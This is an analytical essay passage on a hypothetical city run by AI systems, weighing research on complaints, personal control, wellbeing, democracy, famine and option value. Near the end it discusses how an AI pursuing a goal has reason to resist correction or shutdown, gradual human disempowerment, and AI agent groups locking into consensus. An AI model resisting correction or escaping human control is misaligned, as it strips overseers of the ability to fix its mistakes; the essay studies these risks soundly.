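Homicide counts are reliable largely because silencing people does little to lower them. Complaint counts do fall when people are silenced, so a government that wants to learn from complaints should reward officials for resolving them to the complainant's satisfaction, regardless of how many there are.

Measures that depend on people speaking up also require that complaining is safe. A law that protects complainants isn't enough to show this. Researchers could compare the later housing, jobs and medical care of people who complained with those of similar people who didn't. If the people who complained did worse, a low number of complaints would be very weak evidence that people are well.

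Someone other than the manager also has to collect the data. In England and Wales, interviewers ask a sample of households about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. A police force that discourages people from reporting crimes can lower its own figures but not the survey's, so a widening gap between the two may mean that the police figures are missing more crimes.

| Order metric | Can silencing people improve it? | Possible independent check |
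|---|---|---|
| Homicides | Hardly | Death registers and missing-person reports |
| Burglaries recorded by police | Yes | Household surveys about crime |
| Complaints to officials | Yes | Interviews with people who used the service |
| Protests | Yes | Reporters who don't depend on the government |
| Residents who say they are content | Yes | List experiments run by outsiders |

We can accept the managed city's low crime as real because the city's description guarantees that no crime is actually occurring. The figure for residents' contentment is not reliable in this way, since it would improve if unhappy residents kept silent, and nobody knows whether it is safe to complain. The AI systems also run everything, presumably including the statistics office.

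An absence of complaints should make an outsider more suspicious. Suppose that in an excellent city of a million people, only one resident in a thousand has a serious grievance in a given year. If half of those people would speak up when it was safe, the city should receive about 500 complaints that year. If it receives none, either far fewer people have serious grievances or people can't or won't complain, and the second explanation is much more likely.

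The best single test of whether a city's residents are well might be to let them leave, offer each a home elsewhere and count how many go. East Germany's emigration figures revealed discontent before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, but the drop afterwards reflected the closed border rather than greater contentment. If nearly everyone stayed when free to leave, that would be better evidence of welfare than any number of residents saying they were content, though some would stay for their families or because the city was the only life they knew.

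## Does control over one's life add to wellbeing once safety and comfort are provided?

Even if all residents of the managed city are truly content, they might be happier with more say over their lives. If control reliably makes people feel better or rate their lives higher, supporters of the second position should object to the city too. If it doesn't, supporters of the third position have to argue that agency is good even for people who feel no better for having it. Researchers have studied this question extensively, but much of their work can't separate cause from effect.

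A care home is the closest existing thing to a small managed city. Staff keep residents fed, warm and safe, and often decide when they eat, wash and go to bed.

### Plants on the fourth floor

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported the best-known experiment on this question in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that many nursing home residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide. They picked two floors with similar residents in a home in Hamden, Connecticut. The administrator told people on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could choose which night to watch a film, and each had a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, and nurses watered the residents' plants.

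Three weeks later, residents on the fourth floor had improved more than those on the second in alertness, participation and general wellbeing. The World Database of Happiness lists the residents' own happiness ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second.

A relative gain of half a point is large for a talk and a houseplant, but only 45 of the 91 residents supplied these ratings. The second-floor residents had also just heard a speech about how the staff would look after everything, so they weren't getting ordinary care. That speech may have made them feel worse, which would explain some of the gap.

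The more serious problem is that Langer and Rodin assigned the treatments to floors, not individuals. If the fourth floor had a kinder night nurse, her effect would look like an effect of control. With only one floor in each condition, no statistical test can separate the two effects.

### The death rates and the correction

Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 people in the fourth-floor group had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 in the second-floor group (30%). Langer and Rodin reported a test statistic of z = 3.14, which would make the difference very unlikely to be due to chance, and the result made the study famous.

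The calculation was wrong. A published correction cut z to about 1.7, and Langer and Rodin then called the result "only marginally significant". Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, puts the corrected p-value at 0.08, meaning that if control made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in twelve. He also found no significant difference when he ran a more common test on the death counts. Based on those counts, the odds of dying on the second floor could plausibly have ranged from slightly lower than on the fourth to nearly seven times higher.

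These data, from a study of 91 people, can't show whether control helps people live longer. Hall concludes in *Hotels and houseplants* that there was no true effect on mortality, but that is too strong, because a study this small could easily miss a real effect.

Few readers noticed the correction. The psychologist James Coyne counted 848 scholarly citations of the plant study and six of the correction, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, a column in the care-home trade publication McKnight's.

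### What happened when the visits stopped

In another experiment from the same period, Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home over about two months. He divided 40 residents into four groups. The first group chose when visitors came and how long they stayed. The second had the same visits and knew in advance when they would happen, but didn't choose them. The third had the same visits at unpredictable times, and the fourth had no visits.

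The residents who controlled the visits did better than those with random visits or none, but the residents who only knew the schedule did just as well. The benefit may have come from having something to look forward to, which a good timetable can provide without giving anyone control.

In 1978 Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported that, after the study ended, the two groups that had benefited declined sharply in health and in "zest for life", while the other two groups stayed about the same. The World Database of Happiness describes the zest measure as a scale from 1 ("completely hopeless") to 9 ("extremely enthusiastic about life").

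This result is weaker evidence that withdrawing control is harmful than writers often suggest. The residents who had never controlled anything also declined, and both groups had lost a regular visitor they were expecting. With ten people in each group, a few illnesses could also have changed the result. Still, it is a reason for caution about the trial proposed earlier, in which the managed city would let its residents run their schools for ten years. If the systems then took the schools back, those residents might end up worse off than if they had never run them.

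### Later care-home research

Later experiments in care homes haven't settled whether control improves wellbeing. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* used much the same design as Langer and Rodin, with only 14 residents in each group. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* reports that adverse health events fell after homes made their layout and routines more homelike. That is encouraging, but such reorganisations change many things at once, so the improvement may not be due to greater control.

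*A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), the best summary, pooled 18 studies and found a correlation of 0.33 between residents' experience of autonomy and how well they were doing, which included physical health and willingness to rely on staff as well as mood. Across eight studies, feeling controlled had a correlation of −0.16 with this same outcome. It was linked to worse psychological wellbeing (−0.28) but not to physical wellbeing (0.02).

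A correlation of 0.33 is fairly large for research of this kind, although it accounts for only about 11% of the variation. Wellbeing may produce autonomy as well as the reverse, because healthier residents can do more for themselves and staff probably give them more say. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomised trials, too few to pool. One reduced residents' anxiety and the other got them to exercise more.

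The measures of autonomy also cover more than making one's own decisions. Many of the pooled results come from scales that include feeling competent and close to other people, so someone with good friends in the home would score higher even if she decided nothing. When the measure was whether residents felt listened to and respected, the correlation was 0.26. In the psychological theory behind this research, people act autonomously when they willingly endorse what they do, so a resident of the managed city who likes the job the systems gave her could score well.

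The interviews in the same review are more informative than the averages. Residents said they wanted to choose what they ate, make their own beds, arrange their closets and have staff knock before coming in. One complained that some people had to go to bed at six in the evening. But many were happy to leave cooking to someone else, and some found it a relief to depend on staff they trusted.

The managed city's residents already choose their meals, clothes and entertainment. So even if we accept the care-home research, it mostly supports giving people choices they have in the city anyway. It provides much less evidence about choosing a career or governing a school.

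### Control at work

Work is a better setting for studying control, because people spend much of their lives there and the decisions matter more. The Whitehall II study has followed more than 10,000 British civil servants since the 1980s. All had secure office jobs in a rich country, but some had far more say than others over how they did their work.

In 1997 Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and colleagues reported that civil servants who twice rated their jobs low in control had nearly double the odds of developing heart disease over the next few years, compared with those who twice rated them high. Because low mood might bias people's ratings of their own jobs, the researchers also had personnel managers rate the jobs, and low control on those ratings predicted heart disease too. Later work on the same civil servants found that control also protected mental health.

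People in low-control jobs also differ from other workers in childhood health, education and other ways, and adjusting for the differences researchers measured may not account for all of them. Larger studies have also found weaker effects. In 2012 Mika Kivimäki and colleagues pooled data on nearly 200,000 European workers and found that people whose jobs combined high demands with low control had a 23% higher risk of heart disease. That increase is worth preventing, but it is much smaller than a doubling of the risk.

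The most useful evidence comes from an experiment by Phyllis Moen, Erin Kelly and colleagues with 867 information technology workers at a large American company. They randomly assigned some work groups to a new programme that gave employees more control over when and where they worked, and trained managers to be more supportive of their lives outside work. Over 12 months, the programme reduced burnout, stress and psychological distress, and raised job satisfaction.

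These workers were already safe and comfortable, so the study is close to a direct test of the question. But the benefits appeared mainly among workers first surveyed before the company announced a merger. The programme had few effects on those first surveyed afterwards, perhaps because control over their hours mattered less when they might lose their jobs. Support from managers may also account for some of the benefit.

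### Why losing a job hurts so much

Unemployment sharply lowers life satisfaction, and lost income explains only a small part of the drop. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann showed this in 1998 with a survey that interviewed the same German men every year. They compared each man with himself at other times, so the result cannot be explained by gloomy people being more likely to be unemployed.

Two later German studies complicate the conclusion that people need purposeful activity and would be miserable in a city that took their work away.

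Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed people how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. Unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives, but their days were about as pleasant overall. They felt a little worse than employed people during the same activities, but this was offset by their spending less time working and commuting. A life-satisfaction theorist would therefore say that unemployment is very bad for them, while a hedonist who trusted these data would call it roughly neutral.

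Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found that long-term unemployed people become noticeably more satisfied with their lives when they retire, even though their daily lives hardly change. This is probably because society no longer expects them to have a job. Much of the harm unemployment does to wellbeing may therefore come from falling short of a norm, and that norm could be different in a society run by AI.

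### Does having a vote make people happier?

All of this concerns control over one's own life, which is different from political freedom. A person who votes in a city of a million controls almost nothing by doing so, and someone who can't vote may still have a great deal of control over her career, marriage and home. Evidence that one of these is beneficial therefore doesn't show that the other is.

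The most cited study on political participation and wellbeing comes from Switzerland, where cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum or change a law. In 2000 the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer compared the life satisfaction of more than 6,000 residents with a 1-to-6 index of these rights. The share of people giving their lives the top rating was about 2.8 percentage points higher for each extra point on the index, after adjusting for income, employment and other personal characteristics.

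Frey and Stutzer tested whether people value the right to take part in direct democracy itself or only the better policies that result. They compared citizens with foreigners, who benefit from their canton's policies but can't vote. If only policies mattered, direct democracy should help foreigners about as much as citizens. It helped them less, which suggests that citizens get something from being able to take part.

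However, Switzerland has only 26 cantons, and the French-speaking ones tend to have weaker direct democracy, so differences in culture or in how people answer survey questions could produce the same pattern. In 2008, David Dorn and colleagues used newer data and found no robust relationship once they accounted for language and other cultural differences. Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro and Matthew Winters found that voters in Latin America were more satisfied with their lives than non-voters, but concluded that happiness probably leads people to vote rather than the other way round.

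Benjamin Olken ran an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were about to choose a local project, such as a road or a well. Randomly selected villages chose by direct vote, and the rest used the usual meetings, which tended to attract the local elite. The two methods led to fairly similar projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied with them and more willing to contribute.

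This is good evidence that people like decisions more when they have had a say, even if their say changes little. Residents of the managed city would probably like their schools somewhat less if its systems chose them than if the residents had voted for the same schools themselves. But the study measured satisfaction with a project, and people can be pleased about a well without being noticeably happier overall.

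### Freedom across countries

Some of the strongest claims for freedom come from international surveys. The World Values Survey asks people to rate, from 1 to 10, how much "freedom of choice and control" they feel they have over the way their lives turn out. Paolo Verme reported in 2009, using data from more than 80 countries, that the answer predicted life satisfaction better than health, employment, income, marriage or religion did.

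The result is less impressive than it sounds, because both questions ask people to judge their lives in general, on the same scale and in the same interview. Someone in a good mood, or someone who habitually picks high numbers, will give high answers to both. Suppose these tendencies account for a fifth of the variation in answers to each question. Answers to two unrelated questions would then have a correlation of 0.2, and a true correlation of only 0.16 would show up as about 0.33, the figure from the care homes. Correlations with income and marital status aren't inflated in this way, so comparing them with this figure is unfair.

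In 2008, Ronald Inglehart and colleagues avoided some of these problems by looking at changes over time. Happiness had risen in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data, and the rise tended to be larger where people's sense of free choice had grown. They argue that economic growth, democracy and social tolerance make people feel freer, and that feeling freer makes them happier. The way people in a country answer surveys probably changes slowly, so this evidence is more convincing than a comparison of countries at one point in time. But many other things improved in these countries over the same period. Russia also fits the argument poorly, because Russians gained competitive elections around 1990 and their life satisfaction fell as the economy collapsed.

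Ronald Fischer and Diana Boer used different measures in 2011, combining studies of anxiety, burnout and general psychological distress from 63 countries and about 420,000 people. People in more individualist countries did better, and once the researchers took individualism into account, national wealth added little. Shared answering habits are less of a worry here, because the measure of individualism didn't come from the people who reported their anxiety. But individualism is a rating of a whole culture, and a country can score highly because people expect to live apart from their parents, which doesn't mean they have control over their lives or can vote.

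The World Happiness Report uses a simpler question, which asks people whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. The answers are one of six factors the report uses to explain why average life ratings differ between countries. In recent editions, a country where 90% of people are satisfied with their freedom has an average life rating a little over a tenth of a point higher, on a 0 to 10 scale, than one where 80% are, with the other five factors held equal. The share of people who have someone to count on in times of trouble is roughly twice as strongly linked to life ratings per percentage point. Again, people's answers about freedom may partly reflect how satisfied they are with life in general.

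### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore and the UAE are counterexamples to the view that people need political freedom to be happy. Both ranked near the top of Gallup's index of order, but Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100, gave Singapore 48 and the UAE 18 in 2025.

| | Average life rating, World Happiness Report 2025 |
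|---|---|
| Finland | 7.7 |
| UAE | 6.8 |
| Germany | 6.8 |
| United Kingdom | 6.7 |
| United States | 6.7 |
| Singapore | 6.6 |
| France | 6.6 |

People in the UAE rate their lives about as highly as Germans do, and Singaporeans about as highly as the French. Some respondents may be hiding discontent, but they would have to hide a lot of it for the UAE or Singapore to belong near the bottom of the world ranking. The simplest explanation is that many people in both countries live well without much political power.

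The UAE average also leaves out many of the people for whom the arrangement failed. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, most of whom came for work, and those who are unhappy there or lose their jobs often leave. Both countries are also very rich. Singapore's income per person is well above Finland's, yet its average rating is more than a point lower. That might be due to limited freedom, long working hours, or a habit of giving modest answers, and we can't tell which by comparing two countries.

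We can learn little about the managed city from these countries, because people there make important decisions for themselves. A Singaporean can change careers, start a business, marry whom she likes (within the law) and emigrate. Roughly nine in ten people in Singapore and the UAE tell Gallup they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. These countries are evidence that people can rate their lives highly with limited political freedom, but not that they can do so without personal control, because most people there have it.

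### When people would rather not choose

More choice can also make people feel worse. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, shoppers could taste jams from a display of either 6 or 24. Of those who stopped at the small display, 30% later bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one. But large selections put people off in some circumstances and attract them in others. When Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect of having more options was close to zero. Being overwhelmed by a choice of products also doesn't show that someone wants others to make major decisions for her, such as whom to marry.

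Decisions in which every option is terrible are a stronger counterexample. Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar interviewed French and American parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. Doctors usually made the decision in France, while parents made it in the United States. The American parents tended to express more guilt and anger, and to keep wondering whether they had done the right thing, though few of them wished they'd had no say. The study was small, and the two countries differ in other ways, but a managed city could plausibly spare people pain by taking such decisions away from them.

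The value of choosing for oneself also varies between cultures. In another of Iyengar and Lepper's studies, white American children worked hardest at puzzles they had picked themselves, while Asian American children worked hardest at puzzles they believed their mothers had picked. Still, the one Chinese study in Bradshaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between autonomy and wellbeing, the same as in France, so control may matter outside the West too. The children may have felt that a mother's choice was partly their own. It is unclear whether anyone could feel that way about a choice made by a city's computer systems.

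### What this implies for the managed city

The evidence supports the claim that personal control improves wellbeing, even for people who are already safe and comfortable. The strongest evidence is the experiment with the technology workers. The effect is probably modest for most people, and smaller than the raw correlations suggest. The evidence that political freedom improves wellbeing is much weaker. People seem to like decisions more when they have had a vote, but nobody has shown convincingly that having a vote makes them noticeably more satisfied with their lives.

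In the hypothetical trial, residents got back both their votes and their choice of work, and average life satisfaction fell from 8 to 7.8. The evidence here suggests that choosing their own work would be more likely to raise the average than lower it, and that the votes might hardly affect it. A supporter of the second position therefore has a decent reason to let residents choose their jobs, but would need another reason to give them elections.

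All of these studies involve people who grew up expecting to make decisions. The German pensioners felt better once nobody expected them to work, so residents who had never known anyone to choose a career might not miss it as an American programmer would. The city's effect on measured wellbeing would then be smaller than one would predict from these studies, which is also what someone worried about adaptive preferences would expect.

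## Can a stable society still correct its mistakes?

Even if the managed city's residents really are content and wouldn't be any happier with more control, their grandchildren could be badly off. A policy that suits people now may harm people fifty years from now, and the residents can neither overrule the systems nor replace them, so they couldn't correct it.

### Trying things out

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that a society needs "different experiments of living". Nobody knows in advance which ways of life are good, and people differ enough that the same way of life may suit some people and make others miserable. So people should be free to try unusual lives, as long as they don't harm others. A failed experiment mostly harms those who chose it, while a successful one can be copied, so even people who never try anything new benefit.

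Residents of the managed city can experiment with food and clothes, but not with work, schooling or government. If some other way of raising children would make them much happier, they might never find out, because no parent can try it.

Karl Popper made a related argument about governments in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He favoured piecemeal reform, in which a government changes one institution at a time and compares the results with what it expected. If it changes everything at once, it can't tell which change caused which result, and its errors are much larger. Any big change upsets people, so a government with a grand plan has to ignore many complaints, and it will end up ignoring justified ones too.

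Some reforms can't be piecemeal. Sweden, for example, had to move all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on the same day in 1967. But Sweden could have moved back, and Popper cared more about being able to reverse a reform than about the size of each step. He thought the most important question in politics was how to limit the damage bad rulers do and remove them without bloodshed, rather than who should rule.

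### The value of being able to go back

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible choice has a hidden drawback if people will learn something relevant later, because they can't use what they learn to change it. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose a city is replacing its teachers with AI tutors. It can close its schools and teacher-training colleges for good, or it can keep some of them in reserve. Count the city's welfare in points over two periods of twenty years:

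- Without a reserve, the city gets 10 points in the first period. In the second, there is an 80% chance of another 10 and a 20% chance that the tutors turn out to have stunted their pupils in some way, which cuts welfare to 2.
- Keeping the reserve costs 1 point, so the city gets 9 in the first period. If the tutors turn out well, it drops the reserve and gets 10 in the second. If they don't, it brings back the teachers and gets 9.

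The expected totals are:

No reserve: 10 + (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 2) = 18.4

Reserve: 9 + (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 9) = 18.8

Closing the schools looks best today, but the slightly worse choice has the higher total because the city can revise it.

The second total assumes that someone will notice the damage and be able to act on it. Let *q* be the chance of that. If nobody acts, the city drops the reserve anyway and ends up with 2 points instead of 9. The expected gain from keeping the reserve is then

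0.2 × *q* × 7 − 1 = 1.4*q* − 1

This is positive only if *q* is above about 71%. The reserve would waste money in a city where complaints rarely reach anyone who can act on them.

The example doesn't show that a city should always keep a reserve. If the chance of damage were 10% instead of 20%, the reserve wouldn't be worth keeping, even if someone were certain to notice the damage.

### Famine and a free press

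The best-known evidence that political freedom helps a society notice its mistakes comes from Amartya Sen's work on famine. Sen claims that no functioning democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. He argues that leaders who face elections and critical newspapers have a strong incentive to prevent famine, and that reporters tell the government things its own officials would rather hide.

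Sen's main example is the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. According to Sen, the central government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. No newspaper could correct the figure, and the government kept its disastrous policies for about three years.

Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested part of this argument in 2002 by comparing Indian states. When crops failed or floods came, governments distributed more food and relief in states where more people read newspapers. The comparison is useful because all the states were in the same democracy, although states with more newspaper readers may also have differed in other ways.

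Critics of the universal claim include the political scientist Olivier Rubin, who argued in 2009 that democracies had failed to prevent famines in Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders can reply that these weren't substantial famines or fully functioning democracies, but if they adjust the definitions of the claim after every counterexample, we learn little from it. The weaker claim that democracies are much less likely to have very large famines looks safe.

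Sen himself, with Jean Drèze, identified a more important limitation. India avoided major famines after independence, but its ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that, by their 1989 estimate, India's extra deaths over eight years exceeded the toll of the Chinese famine. A free press exposes sudden disasters well but is much worse at getting governments to deal with chronic hunger, which is rarely newsworthy. The managed city has no want, so its mistakes would more likely be slow and undramatic, and a free press might miss some of those too.

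### Democracy and growth

Some people think a capable government does better when nobody can obstruct it. ProMarket (2018) quotes the columnist Tom Friedman, who wrote that a one-party state led by "a reasonably enlightened group of people" can impose difficult but necessary policies. A supporter of AI management could make the same argument for an AI system with reasonably good judgment.

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) used country data from 1960 to 2010 to estimate that becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 20% in the long run, on average. The main difficulty is that dictatorships often fall during recessions, so new democracies often start out poor for reasons unrelated to democracy. The researchers therefore adjusted for each country's lasting characteristics and for the path of its GDP before the change.

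The economic gains from democracy come slowly. Acemoglu told MIT News that democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years, but are about 20% richer after 25. Someone who judged a new democracy after its first government's term would probably conclude that it had failed.

Other economists have questioned the estimate. In 2016 Julia Ruiz Pozuelo and colleagues asked 165 country experts why transitions to democracy had happened. The study found no growth effect from transitions with largely non-economic causes, which suggests that the usual result reflects recovery from a crisis. Markus Eberhardt allowed the effect to differ between countries and estimated a long-run gain closer to 10%. The 20% figure is far from settled, but a moderate benefit still seems more likely than none.

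Even if the finding is right, error correction may account for only part of the effect. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that democracy helps by increasing investment and schooling, encouraging economic reform, improving public services and reducing unrest. Of these, only reform clearly involves correcting mistakes. The effect on unrest suggests that a society doesn't have to choose between order and the power to change its government.

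### Why a manager might stop serving people

Suppose the city's systems serve the residents well today. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to doubt that this would last. They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. The argument runs roughly as follows:

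1. A state needs people to work, pay taxes, fight and obey. If it treats them badly enough, they can strike, emigrate or rebel.
2. Companies likewise need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.
3. AI could replace people in nearly all these roles, because it would be cheaper or better.
4. Institutions would then have much less reason to look after people, and competition would push them towards whatever made them grow.
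5. People who had already lost their economic influence would find it hard to use politics to get it back, and the reverse.

A society can lose the ability to correct its mistakes even if no AI system seeks power. In the managed city, a general strike would achieve nothing, because nobody needs the strikers' labor.

This argument has some historical support. Governments funded by oil often tax their citizens little and listen to them little. Norway also has a lot of oil, but its government serves its people well, probably because the country was already a democracy when it found the oil. Institutions can keep serving people for at least a few decades after the original incentive weakens, so it may matter a lot whether a society becomes democratic before it adopts AI management.

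*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes on the Alignment Forum, objects that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners, and if the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. People would also remain the main consumers of culture. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few owners and officials end up with nearly all the power. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI (AI that reliably does what people want) is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

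Defenders of the original argument reply that companies and states, not individuals, build and run most AI systems, so a system could follow a company's instructions perfectly even if the company no longer served anyone in particular. This reply is plausible, though it is hard to say how strong the effect would be. The city's residents lose out whether power goes to forty shareholders or to nobody, so the dispute matters less to them than it seems.

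The same notes also object that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that people could deal with the problem as it emerged, because it would develop slowly. The second objection assumes that people would still have the means to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict and organised resistance, which have redirected many earlier technologies. That is a fair criticism of a forecast about today's societies, where people can still vote, sue and go on strike, but it is much less reassuring about a city that has already taken those powers away.

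### When a group of AI systems gets stuck

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about relying on AI systems to correct each other. The researchers grouped 50 copies of one model and had them choose between two opposing opinions, such as globalism and nationalism, or cats and dogs. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw what all the others supported and had to pick a side. The team repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

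One formula described nearly all the results. If *m* is the group's lead for the first opinion, from −1 (everyone against) to 1 (everyone in favour), the chance that an agent picks that opinion is

*P* = ½ × (tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1)

Here *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, *h* measures the model's own leaning toward the first opinion, and the function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. When *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group picks the first opinion about 60% of the time. If 90% of the others hold the second opinion, that falls to about 6%. A group that starts out this way therefore tends to keep the second opinion, even though its members lean toward the first. If *h* were 0.3, their own leaning would be strong enough to move the group to the first opinion.

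In tests of real models, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5-mini. After outside pressure had pushed groups to one side, some stayed there even when the pressure ended. Others recovered, and Gemma agents always returned to supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels.

These agents had no memory, saw no evidence and couldn't argue, whereas a system running a hospital would have much more information to act on, including patient deaths. De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it holds the view opposite to the one it would reach from an even split, so a misaligned group's view isn't necessarily wrong. Still, the experiment shows that a group of AI systems can reach stable agreement for reasons unrelated to the merits of what they agree on. This is another reason to give little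 weight to the 98% approval rate among the ten Claude agents in the Emergence AI simulation.

Including people in a group with AI agents may not solve the problem. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that a larger share of AI agents in a mixed group narrows the range of what members express and strengthens the pressure to conform. People were less willing to adopt expressions they thought came from an AI, which works against these effects.

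### A good future that could have been far better

The city might get worse, but it might also stay as good as it is now for ever, when it could have become much better. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, that this kind of loss could be larger than the loss from catastrophe.

He suggests, as an illustration close to his own views, that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that a surviving future would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. This result depends almost entirely on the 10% estimate.

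To defend a low figure, MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" with happy people, great freedom, no war and a restored natural world. They think even this society could lose most of its possible value through one serious moral mistake, perhaps about how to treat digital minds or about what wellbeing is. They compare value to a product of several factors. If a society scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth, the average of its scores is 0.82 but their product is 0.1.

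Their example about wellbeing applies closely to the managed city. If hedonism is true, a society that sacrifices pleasure for achievement wastes a great deal, but if it is false, a society of blissful people who do nothing may be missing most of what matters. When a city's systems settle on one theory for everyone, the welfare of all its residents depends on that theory being right.

Much of the shortfall in *Better Futures* depends more on how many people exist than on how well off they are. On some of the moral views MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, a future confined to our solar system loses nearly all possible value simply because it contains fewer people than a settled galaxy would. That doesn't make life worse for anyone in the managed city. Their view also implies that we should hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than a guarantee of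 many futures that seem wonderful. They accept that this isn't intuitively obvious and add that it could still be wrong to choose such a gamble for other people.

The part about permanence is easier to accept. MacAskill points out that new inventions, rival powers and the deaths of rulers have all upset bad arrangements, and that advanced AI could weaken each of these. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in its first decade, and uses each period of security to prepare for another twice as long. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime will eventually fall, but if the risk halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

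MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia" rather than committing now to a particular ideal society. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully with many futures still open. The managed city may keep the risk of catastrophe very low, but it doesn't meet the last of these conditions.

### Could a manager be built to accept correction?

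The city's defenders can reply, with good reason, that disorder also prevents people from learning. A government can't compare two ways of teaching children to read while militias are burning down the schools. Some experiments are also too dangerous to allow, which is the concern behind Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

An AI manager might be better at piecemeal reform than any elected government. Since admitting failure couldn't lose it an election, it could assign different rules to districts at random, publish the results and drop whatever failed. It could also make every policy expire after ten years unless renewed. MacAskill recommends explicitly temporary commitments of this kind as a way to keep options open.

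This would answer much of Popper's argument about method, but the manager would still decide what counts as success. If it judged every trial by reported contentment, it could become very good at producing contentment and never discover that contentment was the wrong aim. Mill's experiments are less prone to this problem because the people who try a new way of life can judge it by their own standards.

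A manager that accepts reversal is harder to build than one that runs trials. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed, because the change would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. Even a perfectly corrigible system needs people who can correct it. The city could hold a yearly drill in which residents ran the hospitals and the water supply themselves for a week. Some things would go wrong, and the order metrics would dip. Like the reserve of teachers, the drill would lower welfare slightly each year to raise *q*.

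### Steady outcomes and fixed rules

People who praise stability often mean steady outcomes, such as low crime, reliable food and few riots. They can also mean rules that nobody can change. Switzerland has steady outcomes, and its citizens vote on national questions several times a year. East Germany in the 1970s was also calm, but its citizens could change almost nothing.

Most of the benefits that Hobbes and Barro attribute to stability come from steady outcomes. Revisable rules can help keep outcomes steady, because a government that can drop a failing policy early avoids a larger failure later.

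Some rules should still be hard to change. People need to know that the law on contracts or inheritance will be much the same next year, and a minority needs protection from a majority that turns against it. Other fixed rules, such as a regular date for elections or a ban on closing newspapers, make correction possible. A society can keep these rules fixed and leave nearly everything else open to revision.

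The managed city has steady outcomes, but its residents can't change any of its rules, including the one that puts the systems in charge. If the city gave them the power to overrule the systems and they never used it, no order metric would change. According to the option-value argument, the power would still raise their expected future welfare, provided they would notice a serious mistake and act on it. Quantifying that power before anyone uses it would require a formal measure of flexibility.

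## Can freedom be given a number in a welfare measure?

Standard welfare economics gives no value to options that people never take, including powers they never use. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, illustrates this with Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. She chooses it from many appealing careers in one society, while in another it is the only career open to her.

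Economists usually value an opportunity set, the options open to a person, by its best member. If *u*(*x*) is how much Jill likes option *x*, the value of set *A* is

*V*(*A*) = the highest *u*(*x*) of any *x* in *A*

Her best option is engineering in both societies, so *V* is the same. By this rule, a manager who correctly guesses each resident's favourite option can take away all the others without lowering *V*.

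### When people don't know what they will want

The economist David Kreps proposed a fix in 1979. Suppose Jill will choose a career next year, and her tastes may change before then. There is a 60% chance she will prefer engineering and a 40% chance she will prefer teaching. The career she prefers will be worth 10 to her, and the other will be worth 4.

- If only engineering is open, its expected value is (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 4) = 7.6.
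- If both are open, she gets 10 whatever happens.

Keeping teaching open is therefore worth 2.4 today, even though she will probably never use it. In general, if *p* is the chance of each possible future taste,

*V*(*A*) = sum over tastes of *p* × (the value of the best option in *A* for that taste)

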